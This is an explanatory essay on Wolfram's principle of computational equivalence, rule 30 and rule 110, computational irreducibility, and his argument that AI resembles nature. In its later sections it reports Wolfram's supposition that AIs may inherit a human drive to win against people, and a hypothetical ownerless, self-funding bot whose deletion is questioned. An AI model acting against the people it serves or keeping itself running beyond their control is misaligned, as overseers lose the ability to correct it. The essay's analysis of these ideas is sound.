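# Wolfram's principle of computational equivalence and whether AI differs in kind from nature

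## What the principle of computational equivalence says

The principle of computational equivalence is the claim that nearly everything whose behaviour is not obviously simple performs computations of the same sophistication, whether it is a turbulent fluid, a brain or a few lines of code. Stephen Wolfram, a physicist who founded the company that makes Mathematica, proposed it in his self-published book *A New Kind of Science* (2002). The book reports computer experiments on very simple programs and argues that such programs can account for much of the complexity of the physical world. Wolfram has since applied the principle to artificial intelligence, arguing that it does not differ in kind from natural processes. How well the principle supports this view depends on exactly what it claims and how much of it is true.

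### Cellular automata and universal systems

The main programs in the book are cellular automata. A cellular automaton is a row or grid of cells that changes in steps, with a fixed rule that sets each cell's new colour from the colours of nearby cells. In the simplest kind, the cells form one row, every cell is black or white, and a cell's new colour depends only on its own colour and those of its two immediate neighbours. Three cells have eight possible colour combinations, and a rule assigns black or white to each, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. Wolfram numbered them by reading the eight assigned colours as a binary number.

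Under rule 30 a cell becomes black in two situations: when its left neighbour is black and both it and its right neighbour are white, or when its left neighbour is white and at least one of the other two is black. Starting from a single black cell, and writing 1 for black and 0 for white, the first rows are these:

```
        1
      1 1 1
    1 1 0 0 1
  1 1 0 1 1 1 1
1 1 0 0 1 0 0 0 1
```

At the first step, the black cell stays black because its left neighbour is white and it is black, and the white cells on either side turn black. At the second step, the middle cell turns white because it and its left neighbour are both black. The same rule applies at every later step, but the pattern does not settle down. Its left side forms stripes, its right side stays irregular, and the column running down from the starting cell, which begins 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, passes the standard tests of randomness,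 according to Wolfram · Collatz · Mahler's *Rule 30*, the website of a project on unsolved problems. For many years, Mathematica used rule 30 to generate random integers.

In rule 110, a cell becomes black if it or its right neighbour is black, except when the cell and both its neighbours are black. Small structures form, travel across a regular background and collide. Matthew Cook, who worked as Wolfram's assistant, proved that these collisions make rule 110 universal, meaning that it can carry out any computation a computer can, given a suitable starting state. Cook arranged the starting row so that the moving structures carry symbols and their collisions rewrite a string of symbols exactly as a certain simple rewriting system would. Since that rewriting system is universal, so is rule 110, which can therefore in principle emulate even a machine with far more complicated rules.

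### The principle and its parts

Wolfram states that almost all "processes that are not obviously simple can be viewed as computations of equivalent sophistication". The principle combines an upper limit on computational sophistication with a much bolder claim about how many processes reach it.

Wolfram proposes as a new law of nature that no device built in our universe could exceed the computational power of a universal system. Such a device can be imagined, for instance one containing an infinite table of answers that no computer could work out. He argues that the limit applies to brains too, because any computation that yields actual results has to run as a physical process. His evidence is indirect, in that simple programs have served well as models of natural systems. He thinks a fundamental theory of physics that a universal system could emulate would settle the matter. The limit would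 fail if nature used continuous quantities in a way no digital system could reproduce. This part of the principle is close to the Church–Turing thesis, the view dating from the 1930s that Turing machines (idealised computers that read and write symbols on a tape) can compute everything that can be computed by a definite procedure. Some critics took the whole principle to be that thesis under a new name.

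In the bolder half of the principle, Wolfram claims that almost all processes reach the same maximum level of computational sophistication. The exceptions are obviously simple processes, mainly those that repeat or form nested patterns (the same shape at ever smaller scales). One would instead expect natural processes to occupy many levels, with a weather system somewhere below a brain.

The principle is a claim about processes, and it requires more than universality. A laptop is a universal system even while it displays a blank screen. Wolfram therefore grants that proving a wide range of systems universal would not establish the full principle. The systems would also have to perform sophisticated computations from typical, simple starting states. Cook's proof does not show this even for rule 110, because it needs a carefully arranged starting row.

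It is unclear how one could test such a claim. Wolfram treats the principle as at once a law of nature, an abstract fact and a definition, and allows that it could fail in each of these roles. He also guesses that almost any statement open to ordinary mathematical proof will be largely irrelevant to the true principle. That guess excuses the lack of a proof, but it also protects the principle from refutation. The word "almost" in the principle protects it further by allowing exceptions. Wolfram Science, the book's online edition, describes one class of systems whose patterns look complex although a shortcut exists for computing them, but Wolfram strongly suspects such systems are very rare.

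### Computational irreducibility

The principle's most important consequence for later arguments is a limit on prediction. Predicting a system requires a second system, such as a computer or a scientist using a formula, that reaches the answer first. Wolfram reasons that the predictor can do this in general only if its computations are more sophisticated than the target's, an advantage that traditional science took for granted. If the principle is right, no predictor has this advantage over a target that is not obviously simple, because such a target already computes at the highest level. The only general way to find the outcome is then to go through about as many steps as the system itself, and Wolfram calls such a process computationally irreducible.

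Chaos theory showed that prediction can require exact knowledge of the starting state. Computational irreducibility, as Wolfram defines it, limits prediction even when one knows both the rule and the starting state perfectly, because there is no shortcut to computing the system's steps.

The derivation has a gap, however. "Sophistication" here concerns what a system can compute, while prediction concerns how fast, and two systems may be able to compute exactly the same things at very different speeds. Wolfram closes part of the gap by appealing to universality. A universal system can emulate any predictor, including one designed to outrun it, so a predictor that was always faster would have to be faster than itself. But emulation takes extra steps, and the argument covers the system across all its starting states, which leaves room for shortcuts in many particular runs.

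Shortcuts, where they exist, can save a lot of computation. For cellular automata with repetitive or nested patterns, Wolfram gives procedures that work on the binary digits of the step number. The number 1,000,000 has 20 binary digits, so 20 steps are enough to find a cell's colour after a million steps. But a pattern with a short description doesn't necessarily have a shortcut. Rule 30's pattern follows from one line of logic and one black cell, yet nobody has found a fast way to compute its middle column.

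Even an irreducible process can have features that a shortcut predicts, and Wolfram calls these pockets of reducibility. In rule 110, one can skip ahead a limited number of steps where there are only a few well-separated structures. In rule 30, the colours along any diagonal beside the right edge repeat with a period that is always a power of two, so one can find the colour of a cell near that edge a billion rows down without computing the rows between. This shortcut becomes less useful towards the middle, where the periods are much longer. *Wolfram · Collatz · Mahler* gives the period of the 54th diagonal as 4,194,304 rows, and the centre column lies on an ever deeper diagonal as the pattern grows. Wolfram later extended the idea to physics. According to the explainer *If the universe is irreducible, how is physics even possible?*, he conjectures that general relativity, quantum mechanics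 and statistical mechanics are large pockets of reducibility in an otherwise irreducible universe.

### What is proved and what is conjectured

Cook's theorem is the best evidence for the principle, since rule 110 is among the simplest programs and nobody designed it to compute anything. A second proof concerns a Turing machine with only two internal states and three tape symbols. The principle led Wolfram to conjecture in the book that this machine was universal. His company offered $25,000 for a proof in 2007, and Alex Smith, a computer science student from Birmingham in England, won the prize that year. *A repeating sequence of simple rules creates a universal computer* (2026) showed that three simple rules, each symmetric between left and right, emulate rule 110 when applied in rotation, and that the mixture usually organises itself into rule 110 from a random start.

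So universality doesn't require complicated rules. This doesn't mean that universality is nearly everywhere, because the proved cases are a biased sample. Rule 110, for example, has discrete moving parts from which one can build a computer. Rule 30 has nothing so convenient, which makes it the better test. Wolfram concedes that its behaviour might be too random for anyone to harness, and that doubts can remain until someone proves it universal. He also considers whether some regularity beyond repetition and nesting, which human methods of analysis can't detect, might prevent universality. At first he assumed that such regularity must exist, but he gave up the idea after years of searching without finding it.

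The book offers some evidence that rule 30 is universal but no proof. In *Computing Functions Through the Orbits of Dynamical Systems*, Castronuovo, Dennunzio and Margara (2026) studied a related property. They replaced a few colours in the starting row with variables, so that each later cell holds a logical function of those variables. With five variables there are about 4.3 billion such functions, and rule 30 produces every one somewhere in its pattern from a single simple start. They conjecture that the same holds for any number of variables. Producing every function is a different property from universality in the sense used here, which means that one can encode a program in the starting state and the system will run it.

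Irreducibility is also unproved for rule 30. In *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes*, Wolfram (2019) offered $10,000 for an answer to each of three questions about the centre column: whether it ever starts to repeat, whether black and white occur equally often in the long run, and whether computing its nth cell takes at least about n steps. The third is the question of irreducibility, restricted to this one column. All three were open in October 2026.

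Two papers have made partial progress on them. Condrey (2026), in *Finite Configurations Cannot Generate a Constant Trace in Rule 30*, proved that the centre column can never settle permanently on one colour. In rule 30, two neighbouring columns determine the column to their left, which means that a centre column that stayed one colour for ever would require infinitely many black cells on the left of the starting row. That row has only one black cell. Repeating patterns of period two or more remain possible. *Diagonal Periods and Newton Supports of Rules 30, 86 and 135* (2026) shows that a machine that reads the binary digits of n from last to first and then outputs the nth colour would need at least 8,191 internal states. This rules out small shortcuts of that type, but a larger machine or another type of shortcut could still exist.

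### The objection from intermediate degrees

The most serious objection to the principle comes from computability theory, the branch of logic about which problems a computer can solve at all. Its standard unsolvable problem is the halting problem, which is to decide, for any program and input, whether the program will ever stop. Nearly every proof that another problem is unsolvable shows that solving it would also solve the halting problem. If this were true of every unsolvable problem of this type, they would all be equally hard, and there would be the same two levels in logic as in Wolfram's picture of nature.

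In 1956 Richard Friedberg and Albert Muchnik independently found problems that are unsolvable but easier than the halting problem. Wolfram describes an analogue of their construction in a note to the book, Wolfram Science's *Intermediate degrees*. It starts with two endless rows of white cells and gradually turns some of them black, so that no program can compute either row, even using the other row as a lookup table. For each program the construction picks a cell, waits until the program's answer for that cell is "white", and then turns the cell black. Later changes to the table can undo this, but only finitely often for each program. Neither row is solvable, because a program that could compute one without the table could also do so with the table, by ignoring it. Neither row is as hard as the halting problem, because a program could then use it to compute the other row. Logicians say such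 problems have intermediate degree.

A system built on an intermediate degree is not universal, but it is not obviously simple either, because no computer can predict its outcomes in general. The computer scientist Klaus Sutner constructed cellular automata that realise all the intermediate degrees, of which there are infinitely many, so the fine gradation that Wolfram says does not occur in practice does exist in principle.

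Wolfram answers that these cases are artificial. All the known examples have very intricate rules, and they count as intermediate only if one looks just at the part of their behaviour labelled as output. Inside, the construction runs through every possible program, so it is full of universal components. Later work gives this answer some support. Sutner (2009), in *Computational Processes and Incompleteness*, formally defined Wolfram's notion of a computational process and found that the standard constructions in the style of Friedberg and Muchnik do not yield an intermediate process in that sense. Spector (2020), in *Mathematical results related to the heuristic Principle of Computational Equivalence*, a message to a mailing list for logicians, asked whether anyone knew a natural problem of intermediate degree. Spector pointed to Alistair Lachlan's theorem that no construction of such a problem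 carries over uniformly when every machine gains access to the same extra table of answers. Natural problems tend to carry over in this way, as the halting problem does, so the theorem suggests that natural intermediate problems may not exist.

The objection therefore refutes the claim that all complex processes are equivalent, but not the claim that "almost all" of them are. That weaker claim is about proportions, and nobody has said how to count the processes or where to draw the line for "obviously simple". The principle is best taken as an empirical generalisation with a few striking confirmations. It could be true of the systems found in nature without being a theorem about all possible systems.

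### Reception

The press covered the book widely in 2002, but scientists were mostly unimpressed. The physicist Leo Kadanoff, reviewing it in *Physics Today*, found no new kind of science in it. Steven Weinberg, a Nobel laureate in physics, objected that Wolfram's methods had not satisfactorily explained any real-world system, and compared him to a carpenter who looks at the moon and supposes that it is made of wood. A few reviewers, including the mathematician and novelist Rudy Rucker, thought the book contained valuable insights. Critics generally accepted the theorem about rule 110 but considered it a minor result. The mathematician Lawrence Gray gave the most specific criticism of the principle itself. He found it vague, without directly verifiable predictions, and at odds with the spirit of complexity theory, which aims to draw fine distinctions between computations that Wolfram treats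 as equivalent.

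## Wolfram's argument that AI is like nature

Wolfram has built his case about AI over more than twenty years, in a book, several talks and a series of essays. The parts fit together as three premises and a conclusion:

1. The weather, human brains and AIs all pass the principle's threshold, so their computations are equally sophisticated.
2. Above that threshold, no computational feature separates intelligent systems from the rest.
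3. What makes a mind special to us is therefore its history and its closeness to human concerns.
4. So AIs left to themselves will run as nature does, and we will coexist with them as we do with nature.

### How the argument took shape

The first two premises date from *A New Kind of Science*. In the section *Intelligence in the Universe*, Wolfram argues that sophisticated computation needs neither evolution nor engineers, because very simple rules can produce it. He is answering the traditional view that only something as complicated as a human, with the whole history of life behind it, could be intelligent. Computers had weakened that view, but human engineers still had to build them. In a note to the book, *Philosophical implications*, he concludes that above a certain threshold there is "an ultimate equivalence between possible intelligences". He also revives animism, the ancient belief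 that a spirit like our own drives the complex things in nature. In his computational version, the weather seems wilful to us because its computations are as sophisticated as ours.

In October 2009, Wolfram discussed AI with Gregory Benford, an astrophysicist and science fiction writer, at the Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of AI. According to a live report by The New Atlantis (2009), he proposed searching the space of all possible programs for useful ones. He said that engineers build only what they understand, while nature has no such constraint. He also said that the big question in AI was whether people could create programs with purposes like ours. The report is evidence of his interest in purposes and in programs nobody designed, but not of his whole argument, because it doesn't mention the principle or human extinction.

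Most of the argument was in place two years later, when Wolfram (2011) named the principle in *Imagining the Future with A New Kind of Science*, a talk at the 2011 Summit. He inferred from it a "fundamental equivalence" between turbulence in the atmosphere and the firing of neurons. He added that programs found by searching the computational universe, his name for the set of all possible programs, can be as mysterious in their operation as nature is. He also said the principle had changed his own work. When he was younger, he had expected a great breakthrough to produce artificial intelligence. Once he came to see intelligence as just computation, he stopped waiting and built Wolfram|Alpha, which answers questions by calculating from organised data.

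Wolfram reached his conclusion about coexistence in March 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT. In *Will AIs Take All Our Jobs and End Human History—or Not?*, Wolfram (2023) imagines a world where AIs run the infrastructure and people don't quite know why things happen. He thinks we have always lived like this, because the weather is also a computation that we can predict only in part. He expects surprises from the AIs, perhaps some equivalent of a hurricane or an ice age, and thinks the best we can do is build a civilisation to which such events don't fundamentally matter. In time, there would be a "civilization of AIs" with its own history. We could no longer describe its activity in terms of goals we recognise, but we would coexist with it.

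### Do brains and AIs pass the threshold?

Wolfram himself gives a good reason to doubt premise 1. ChatGPT is a neural network, a large collection of simple units in layers, and its input passes through the layers once to produce the output. The number of steps is therefore the same however hard the question is, whereas a Turing machine can go back over its tape as often as it needs to. In the same essay, Wolfram concluded that a single pass through a network is necessarily "shallow" and cannot be computationally irreducible.

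ChatGPT has one loop, since it adds each piece of text it produces to its input and runs the network again. Wolfram suspected that this loop made it universal in some formal sense, able to emulate a Turing machine by writing out the successive states of the tape at enormous length. But he thought that in practice it did almost nothing but "quite shallow" computation. He thought that brains also specialise in shallow computation, which is why people use computers for anything deeper.

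This is a problem for premise 1 because the principle requires more than universality. A chatbot that could emulate a Turing machine but never does falls below the threshold, like the laptop with a blank screen.

The remark no longer describes current AI. Later models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, and each piece of text they add triggers another pass through the network that depends on the earlier ones. They therefore make heavy use of the loop that mattered only in theory in 2023. In the livestream *Future of Science Technology QA* on 31 October 2025, Wolfram still described the tasks AI can do as ones that people can do more or less immediately, such as telling a cat from a dog. He said that neither people nor language models can run code in their heads, although both can hand it to a computer.

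The mathematics of 2026 does not fit that description. In October, according to AFP's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic each said that one of their models had disproved the exponential time hypothesis, which holds that the time needed to solve a standard kind of logic puzzle must grow exponentially with the puzzle's size. In November, according to VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026), AI systems helped produce a machine-verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Nobody can do such things immediately, because they take long chains of steps that each depend on the ones before.

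Even so, these results don't establish premise 1. A proof is a kind of shortcut. The Riemann hypothesis concerns infinitely many numbers, and a proof settles all of them in a finite number of steps. So AI has shown a great ability to find pockets of reducibility in mathematics, which differs from performing irreducible computations.

Wolfram now thinks that minds work by finding such pockets. In a May 2025 essay, *What If We Had Bigger Brains?*, he describes brains as reducing large amounts of sensory data to a small stream of decisions. They can do this because the world, though irreducible overall, has regularities that let them jump ahead. He calls what brains and neural networks do "distinctly weaker" than general computation. One reason is that general computation may need unlimited memory, while an adult can hold only about five to seven items in working memory. He says a system that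 handled arbitrary computation would be easy to make, but it would be less like a brain and more like a typical system in nature. He applies the same account to AI minds.

This view is compatible with the claim that brains and AIs are computationally like the weather only if the two concern different levels of description. Wolfram regards most neural activity as irreducible and much like other natural processes, with a thin thread of conscious thought drawn from it. In 2011 he compared turbulence with neuron firings, and at that level premise 1 may well be true. The same could hold for the billions of small arithmetical operations inside an AI. But we call brains and AIs intelligent because of their thoughts and decisions, and at that level Wolfram himself finds a weaker kind of computation.

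### Does anything mark off intelligence?

Wolfram supports premise 2 with an analogy to life. In the 2011 talk, he argued that living things on Earth are easy to recognise because their shared history has given them common parts, such as cell membranes and RNA. An abstract definition of life is much harder to give. Wolfram thinks all the candidates fail, so life must be defined either by its shared history or by some required degree of computational sophistication. He thinks the same choice applies to intelligence. If the principle is right, computational sophistication is far too common to serve as a definition, so shared history is the only option left.

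Wolfram illustrates this by imagining a distant future in which human thinking consists of electrons moving around in a block of material, and someone finds the block. He believes it would not be meaningful to ask whether the block is intelligent, since the electrons in an ordinary lump of matter are doing the same kind of thing. The block and the lump would differ greatly in their details and history, but not at a fundamental level. For the same reason, he argues, a complicated radio signal from space would not prove that a civilisation had sent it. For example, Nikola Tesla's supposed signals from Mars turned out to come from the Earth's ionosphere.

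However, two equally sophisticated computations can differ in what they do as well as in their history. One laptop can run both a chess program and a simulation of a storm. The chess program reaches winning positions from a great many starting points, against opponents who are trying to prevent it, and the simulated storm does nothing comparable. We can describe this difference between the two computations without mentioning human history.

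Wolfram later describes more features of this sort in brains, which have many inputs and few outputs, produce a single stream of decisions and depend on shortcuts. He could reply that we pick out these features only because we care about them, but even if that is so, the features are still real. Premise 2 is therefore plausible if it means that minds are no more sophisticated than everything else, but it doesn't follow that they have no distinctive computational features.

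### History and human concerns

Wolfram's clearest account of what makes minds special is in *AI & The Future Of Civilization* (2016), a conversation published by the website Edge. He imagines a box on a desk that thinks as well as any brain. He says the box would have no goals of its own, because ours come from our particular biology, psychology and cultural history. People would have to supply the goals, and machines could increasingly carry them out.

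In the 2023 essay, Wolfram makes the point with ChatGPT. An untrained network with the same structure would also produce text, but nobody would find it meaningful. The trained network also has a large amount of human detail, absorbed from billions of web pages. Wolfram pictures all possible computations laid out in a space where human minds lie close together, animal minds are probably not far off, and the weather is more distant. An AI built to do human-like things would be near us, while an arbitrary program could be anywhere.

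This explains well why people care about ChatGPT and not about a random network of the same size, but it is less convincing as an account of the whole difference between them. Training also gives a network abilities, and not all of these depend on human interests. People chose to care about the Riemann hypothesis, but the validity of a proof does not depend on their interest, and an untrained network could not have helped to find one. Wolfram is more convincing about where the goals come from, at least for now. VentureBeat observed of the November results that human researchers still set the agenda and supplied the initial strategies.

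### From unpredictability to coexistence

Wolfram concludes that AIs will be as hard to predict as nature and that we will be able to live alongside them. Computational irreducibility gives the first claim some support, although he limits it to AIs that really make use of what is possible in the computational universe. He continued to defend this claim in a July 2026 essay, *Towards a Theory of Bugs*, arguing that even AI tools will not be able to eliminate every surprise in a program.

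AI has already produced work that people struggle to follow. Landymore (2026) reported in *Mathematicians Can't Make Sense of How OpenAI's Agents Solved One of the Toughest Math Problems* that the agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, with a proof that mathematicians found close to incomprehensible. Yet this is not much like a hurricane. Although the agents' methods were obscure, they solved a problem that people had posed, which was the intended outcome.

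Unpredictability alone doesn't show that we can coexist with AI as we do with nature. We can live with nature because of facts about our past, and Wolfram concedes that several of these have no counterpart with AI. The difference he resists most is that people choose the rules of AIs but not the laws of nature. He answers that, because of computational irreducibility, we can't work out an AI's eventual behaviour from the rules we gave it. He adds that the laws of nature we perceive depend partly on what kind of observers we are.

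Wolfram accepts that humans and their ancestors have been "co-evolving" with nature for billions of years. In that time we acquired bodies, senses and ways of thinking that exploit nature's pockets of reducibility, which makes much of nature seem predictable to us. We have found no such pockets for AIs, so he expects AIs to be considerably less predictable than nature, at least at first.

He also grants that nature could wipe us out. He doesn't expect it to, because he feels that the natural world is in some kind of equilibrium in which nothing too dramatic will happen, aside from accidents from space. He allows that AIs may be different because they are new. He expects them to reach an equilibrium eventually, as an "ecosystem" that no single AI can dominate, but he sees a danger in the meantime because a few centralised systems might behave less stably. He also does not explain why an equilibrium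 among AIs would have to be good for humans.

Wolfram concedes that AIs may inherit a human "drive to win", perhaps against us, and this concession weakens his analogy more than any other. Evolution gave people this drive through a long struggle for survival, and AIs could pick it up from observing human behaviour. A storm may break through a sea wall, but it has no such drive and will not look for another way in if the wall holds. The drive would also come from the same human material that, on Wolfram's account, makes AIs interesting to us. As a remedy, he proposes an "AI constitution", a set of principles that people would write to override what AIs had inherited, though he admits that nobody could foresee all its consequences.

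### Four senses of "different in kind"

AI might differ in kind from nature in what it can compute, how well it performs, what goals it pursues or what moral worth it has. Wolfram's principle bears directly only on the first of these. If the principle is true, a storm, a brain and an AI all reach the same upper limit on what they can compute, so they do not differ in kind in that respect.

Performance varies enormously below that limit. Wolfram begins his 2025 essay by observing that humans, with about 100 billion neurons, can combine words into an endless range of sentences, while cats, with about 100 million by his figures, apparently cannot. Artificial networks have also passed a series of thresholds in ability as they have grown. He remarks that there would not be much to talk about if the subject were computation in general. So he recognises important differences between minds that the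 principle doesn't capture.

Wolfram regards purpose as a human way of describing things, tied to our history. But he also allows that a purpose sometimes explains what a system does more simply than its mechanism does. For example, a chess program's next move is often easier to predict from its aim of winning than from its code. If the same is true of an AI but not of the weather, the two differ in a way that matters to anyone in the AI's path, even if their computations are equivalent.

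Moral worth is the sense of difference least connected to the principle, though Wolfram tries to link them. He thinks people can be free even though they follow deterministic laws, because their behaviour is irreducible, so nothing can work it out in advance. He argues that anyone who holds people responsible on this basis should hold AIs responsible too. But he also considers the weather irreducible, and people don't hold it responsible for floods. His other considerations are more persuasive. He imagines a bot with no identifiable owner that makes friends online and pays its own running costs from donations, and asks whether we could reasonably delete it. He points out that even if the bot can't feel pain, its human friends can. He also suggests that an AI could build up something irreplaceable over its existence, as a person does, though a single copy might matter less if there were others.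 These are reasons to take an AI's interests or relationships seriously regardless of how sophisticated its computations are.

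## What equivalence leaves out: cost, speed and the ability to win

Two systems with the same upper limit on what they can compute can still differ greatly in how much they get done. Suppose two programs look for a name in an alphabetical list of a million. One reads from the top and needs about 500,000 comparisons on average. The other looks at the middle name, discards the half that can't contain the target, and repeats. Since 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million, it needs about 20 comparisons. Both programs always find the name, so they are equivalent in what they compute. With a billion names, the first needs about 500 million comparisons and the second about 30.

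Speed can decide a contest even when both sides use the same method. If two copies of a chess program play a match, and one gets an hour per move while the other gets a hundredth of a second, the first will win by a wide margin.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson argued in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) that such differences matter to philosophy as well as in practice, including to the debate over whether a computer could have a mind. For example, an imaginary machine could hold a conversation by looking up each reply in a table with an entry for everything the other person might have typed so far. With an alphabet of 30 characters and conversations of 1,000 characters, the table would need about 10¹⁴⁷⁷ entries, while the observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. A person could give the same replies with a brain that fits inside a skull. If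 we ask only what the two can compute, we miss the brain's remarkable ability to do this in so little space.

### Equal limits, unequal costs

The time hierarchy theorem, which Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved in 1965, states that with sufficiently more time, computers can solve problems that no program can solve in less. For example, some problems can be solved in about n³ steps, where n is the length of the input, but no program can solve them in n² steps. For an input of length 1,000, n³ is a billion steps and n² is a million.

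The proof builds a contrary program that takes any program's text as input, runs that program on that text for up to n² steps, and gives the opposite answer. No program that finishes within n² steps can match the contrary program on every input, because their answers differ when the input is that program's own text. The contrary program needs more than n² steps, since emulating another program takes extra work, but n³ is enough.

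The same construction works for larger and larger time limits, so there are infinitely many levels of difficulty. Every universal system can solve all of these problems eventually, so they look alike under Wolfram's principle. Lawrence Gray accused Wolfram of passing over these fine distinctions.

Rule 110 shows how much extra computation an equivalence can hide. Cook's proof first uses a method from 1964 to convert a Turing machine into a tag system, which repeatedly removes symbols from the front of a string and adds others at the end. A tag system can't easily keep track of which symbols are next to each other, so the method represents the contents of the tape by the number of copies of a symbol. Twenty binary digits can then require about a million copies, and each further digit doubles the number. Cook (2009) writes in *A Concrete View of Rule 110 Computation* that people originally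 assumed the emulation needed exponential time.

In 2006 Turlough Neary and Damien Woods found a more complicated encoding that avoids this explosion. *Small weakly universal Turing machines* (2007) gives the time needed to emulate t steps as at most about t³ log t, and mentions a further improvement to t² log t. This is much faster, but still slow. If we ignore constant factors and treat the better figure as exact, rule 110 running at a billion rows per second would take nearly a thousand years to emulate one second's work by a computer that performs a billion steps per second.

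The faster encoding also strengthened Wolfram's case for irreducibility. Because rule 110 can emulate other computations with only a moderate slowdown, a much faster way to predict it would greatly speed up those computations too. According to *The complexity of small universal Turing machines* (2011), even a large number of processors working in parallel can't predict t steps of rule 110 in a time that grows only like a power of the logarithm of t, unless a widely held belief in complexity theory is false. This rules out only enormous speed-ups, and it applies to starting rows in general rather than to each particular row, but it supports irreducibility more firmly than the principle itself does.

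In his 2002 book, Wolfram suspected that natural systems do not differ greatly in how fast they can do a given computation, because almost all the systems in the book could emulate each other in "a quite comparable number of steps". For instance, a Turing machine that updates one cell at a time needs 2t² + 5t − 6 steps to reproduce t steps of a cellular automaton that updates its whole row at once, so reproducing a thousand steps takes about two million. He acknowledged that some systems that branch into exponentially many possibilities might take exponentially long to emulate.

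Neary and Woods's result fits his suspicion. But emulation time measures how long one system takes to run another's method. The two programs that search for a name can run on the same laptop, and the difference in their speed comes entirely from their methods.

In his January 2026 essay *P vs. NP and the Difficulty of Computation*, Wolfram found wide gaps in speed even among tiny programs that compute the same function. He ran all 4,096 Turing machines with two states and two symbols, and 299 of them computed the function that returns its input unchanged. Some of these machines stop after a single step. The two slowest count through binary numbers along the way and take up to 2ⁿ⁺² − 3 steps on an input of n binary digits, so a 20-digit binary number can take them over four million steps. Gaps this wide were rare, occurring only for this function and others very close to it, but programs with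 two states have little room for different methods.

### Where the intelligence lies

Ray Kurzweil, an inventor known for his forecasts of machine intelligence, raised a related objection in a 2002 review of Wolfram's book. He argued that a universal automaton does nothing intelligent until someone puts a suitable program into its starting state, so the intelligence lies in the program and the automaton is only the hardware that runs it. If Kurzweil is right, we can learn little about minds from the universality of rule 110.

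Wolfram replies in his book that, although Cook's proof needs a carefully arranged starting row, a single simple start can generate blocks of cells that correspond to essentially all possible starting rows. The resulting pattern would then include whatever the system would do from any of those rows. Nobody would need to put in a program, because the pattern would already contain every possible computation. Wolfram strongly suspects that rule 30's pattern is like this, although he says it may be "quite impractical to find" the computation one wants.

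That concession grants most of Kurzweil's argument. In a random-looking pattern, a particular block of n cells turns up about once in every 2ⁿ places. Finding a program 1,000 cells long would mean searching about 10³⁰¹ places, and specifying the right place would take about as much information as writing the program down. A library of every possible book would be useless for the same reason. Evolution, learning and engineering produce minds by doing this selection, which the principle doesn't measure.

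Wolfram also answers more boldly that any complex behaviour is already a "lump of computation" equivalent to any other, whether or not we can use it. He compares this with thermodynamics, which treats all sorts of microscopic motions as heat. But the comparison weakens his case, because a cool lake holds far more heat than a boiling kettle, yet only the kettle can drive a small steam engine. Physicists need temperature as well as heat to explain the difference, and an account of minds likewise needs some measure of what a computation can achieve.

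### Which programs win

In *Games between Programs* (June 2026), Wolfram reported a systematic competition between very small programs playing matching pennies. In each round, both players choose one of two actions. The first player gains a point if the actions match and loses one if they differ, and the reverse holds for the second player. An average score per round of 0 means breaking even, and 1 means winning essentially every round.

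The first players he tested were finite state machines. Such a machine has a fixed set of states, each of which prescribes an action, and the opponent's latest move determines the next state, with no randomness. Many machines with different diagrams behave identically, and removing the duplicates left 22 machines with two states and 956 with three. Wolfram played each machine against all the others of its size, and also played machines of different sizes against each other.

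The best 2-state machine averaged only 0.151 against 2-state rivals, while the best 3-state machine averaged 0.593 against them by matching the behavior of many of its opponents. These scores compare only the best machines of each size. A larger machine is not automatically better, and Wolfram notes that the wider spread of scores among 3-state machines is at least partly due to there being more of them.

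For still larger machines, Wolfram used a simple form of evolution. He made random changes to a machine's states and connections, and kept each change unless it lowered the average score. One 10-state machine evolved until it beat all 22 two-state machines. It averaged 0.603 against the 956 three-state machines, although it had evolved only against two-state opponents. He found that it settles into different parts of itself against different opponents, and fails when none of those parts suits the opponent.

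These machines all lie below the principle's threshold. Two finite state machines have only finitely many combinations of states, so their play must eventually repeat, after at most nine rounds for a pair of 3-state machines. Someone could therefore accept the results and still hold that such advantages disappear among more sophisticated programs. Wolfram also tried cellular automata and Turing machines, and the rest of the essay bears on this possibility.

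In the cellular automaton version, the opponent's past moves form the starting row, and the last cell the automaton computes determines the next action. The Turing machines also start with the opponent's moves on the tape. The main results for matching pennies are these:

| Competitor | Opponents | Best average score found |
|---|---|---|
| 2-state finite state machine | 2-state finite state machines | 0.151 |
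| 3-state finite state machine | 2-state finite state machines | 0.593 |
| Evolved 10-state finite state machine | 2-state finite state machines | 1 |
| Evolved 10-state finite state machine | 3-state finite state machines | 0.603 |
| 2-colour cellular automaton | 2-state finite state machines | 0.181 |
| Evolved 6-colour cellular automaton | 2-colour cellular automata | 0.91 |
| 1-state Turing machine | 1-state Turing machines | 0.81 |
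| 2-state Turing machine | 1-state Turing machines | 0.81 |

Cellular automata compete better when they have more colours. Against 2-state finite state machines, the best 2-colour automaton repeats one action forever, but the best 3-colour automata narrowly outscore the other small programs Wolfram compared. Adding a second state did not help the Turing machines he tested. The best score against 1-state opponents was the same among the 4,096 two-state machines as among the 16 one-state machines.

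He also tried the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if neither does. Larger machines again scored higher, though the gain was smaller. The best average payoff against 2-state machines rose from about −0.87 with two states to −0.80 with three and −0.77 with four, and an evolved 10-state machine reached −0.73.

Some of the cellular automaton games look computationally sophisticated. When the automata that Wolfram numbers 6 and 7 play each other, their moves show no sign of repeating, and after 500 steps it is still unclear which will win, even though each behaves simply on its own. But among the 19,683 automata with three colours, the highest scorers tended to behave simply, and those with the most complicated behaviour averaged close to zero.

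Wolfram says that when a program wins systematically, it is typically because its behaviour fits a pocket of reducibility, which lets it beat a whole class of opponents, but that in general one has to run a competition to learn who will win. These are toy games between fixed programs, so they can't be used to predict how AIs would fare against people. In these games, though, a program's ability to win depends on how well it suits its opponents, and the sophistication of its behaviour is a poor guide to that.

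### The argument against an "apex intelligence"

In his 2023 essay, Wolfram considers whether AIs could improve themselves until a single "apex intelligence" dominated everything else, and he thinks computational irreducibility rules this out. He argues that for any achievement one specifies, some program in the computational universe will exceed it. For example, for any limit on running time, some Turing machine runs longer and then halts. He concludes that no system can be the best at everything, so he expects an ecosystem of AIs. He says evolution can never produce an ultimate winning organism for the same reason.

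Wolfram's premise is too strong as stated, because some results cannot be improved on. The 10-state machine in his later experiment beat all 22 of its opponents, which is the best possible record. Similarly, no search that works by comparing names can guarantee finding one among a million in fewer than about 20 comparisons.

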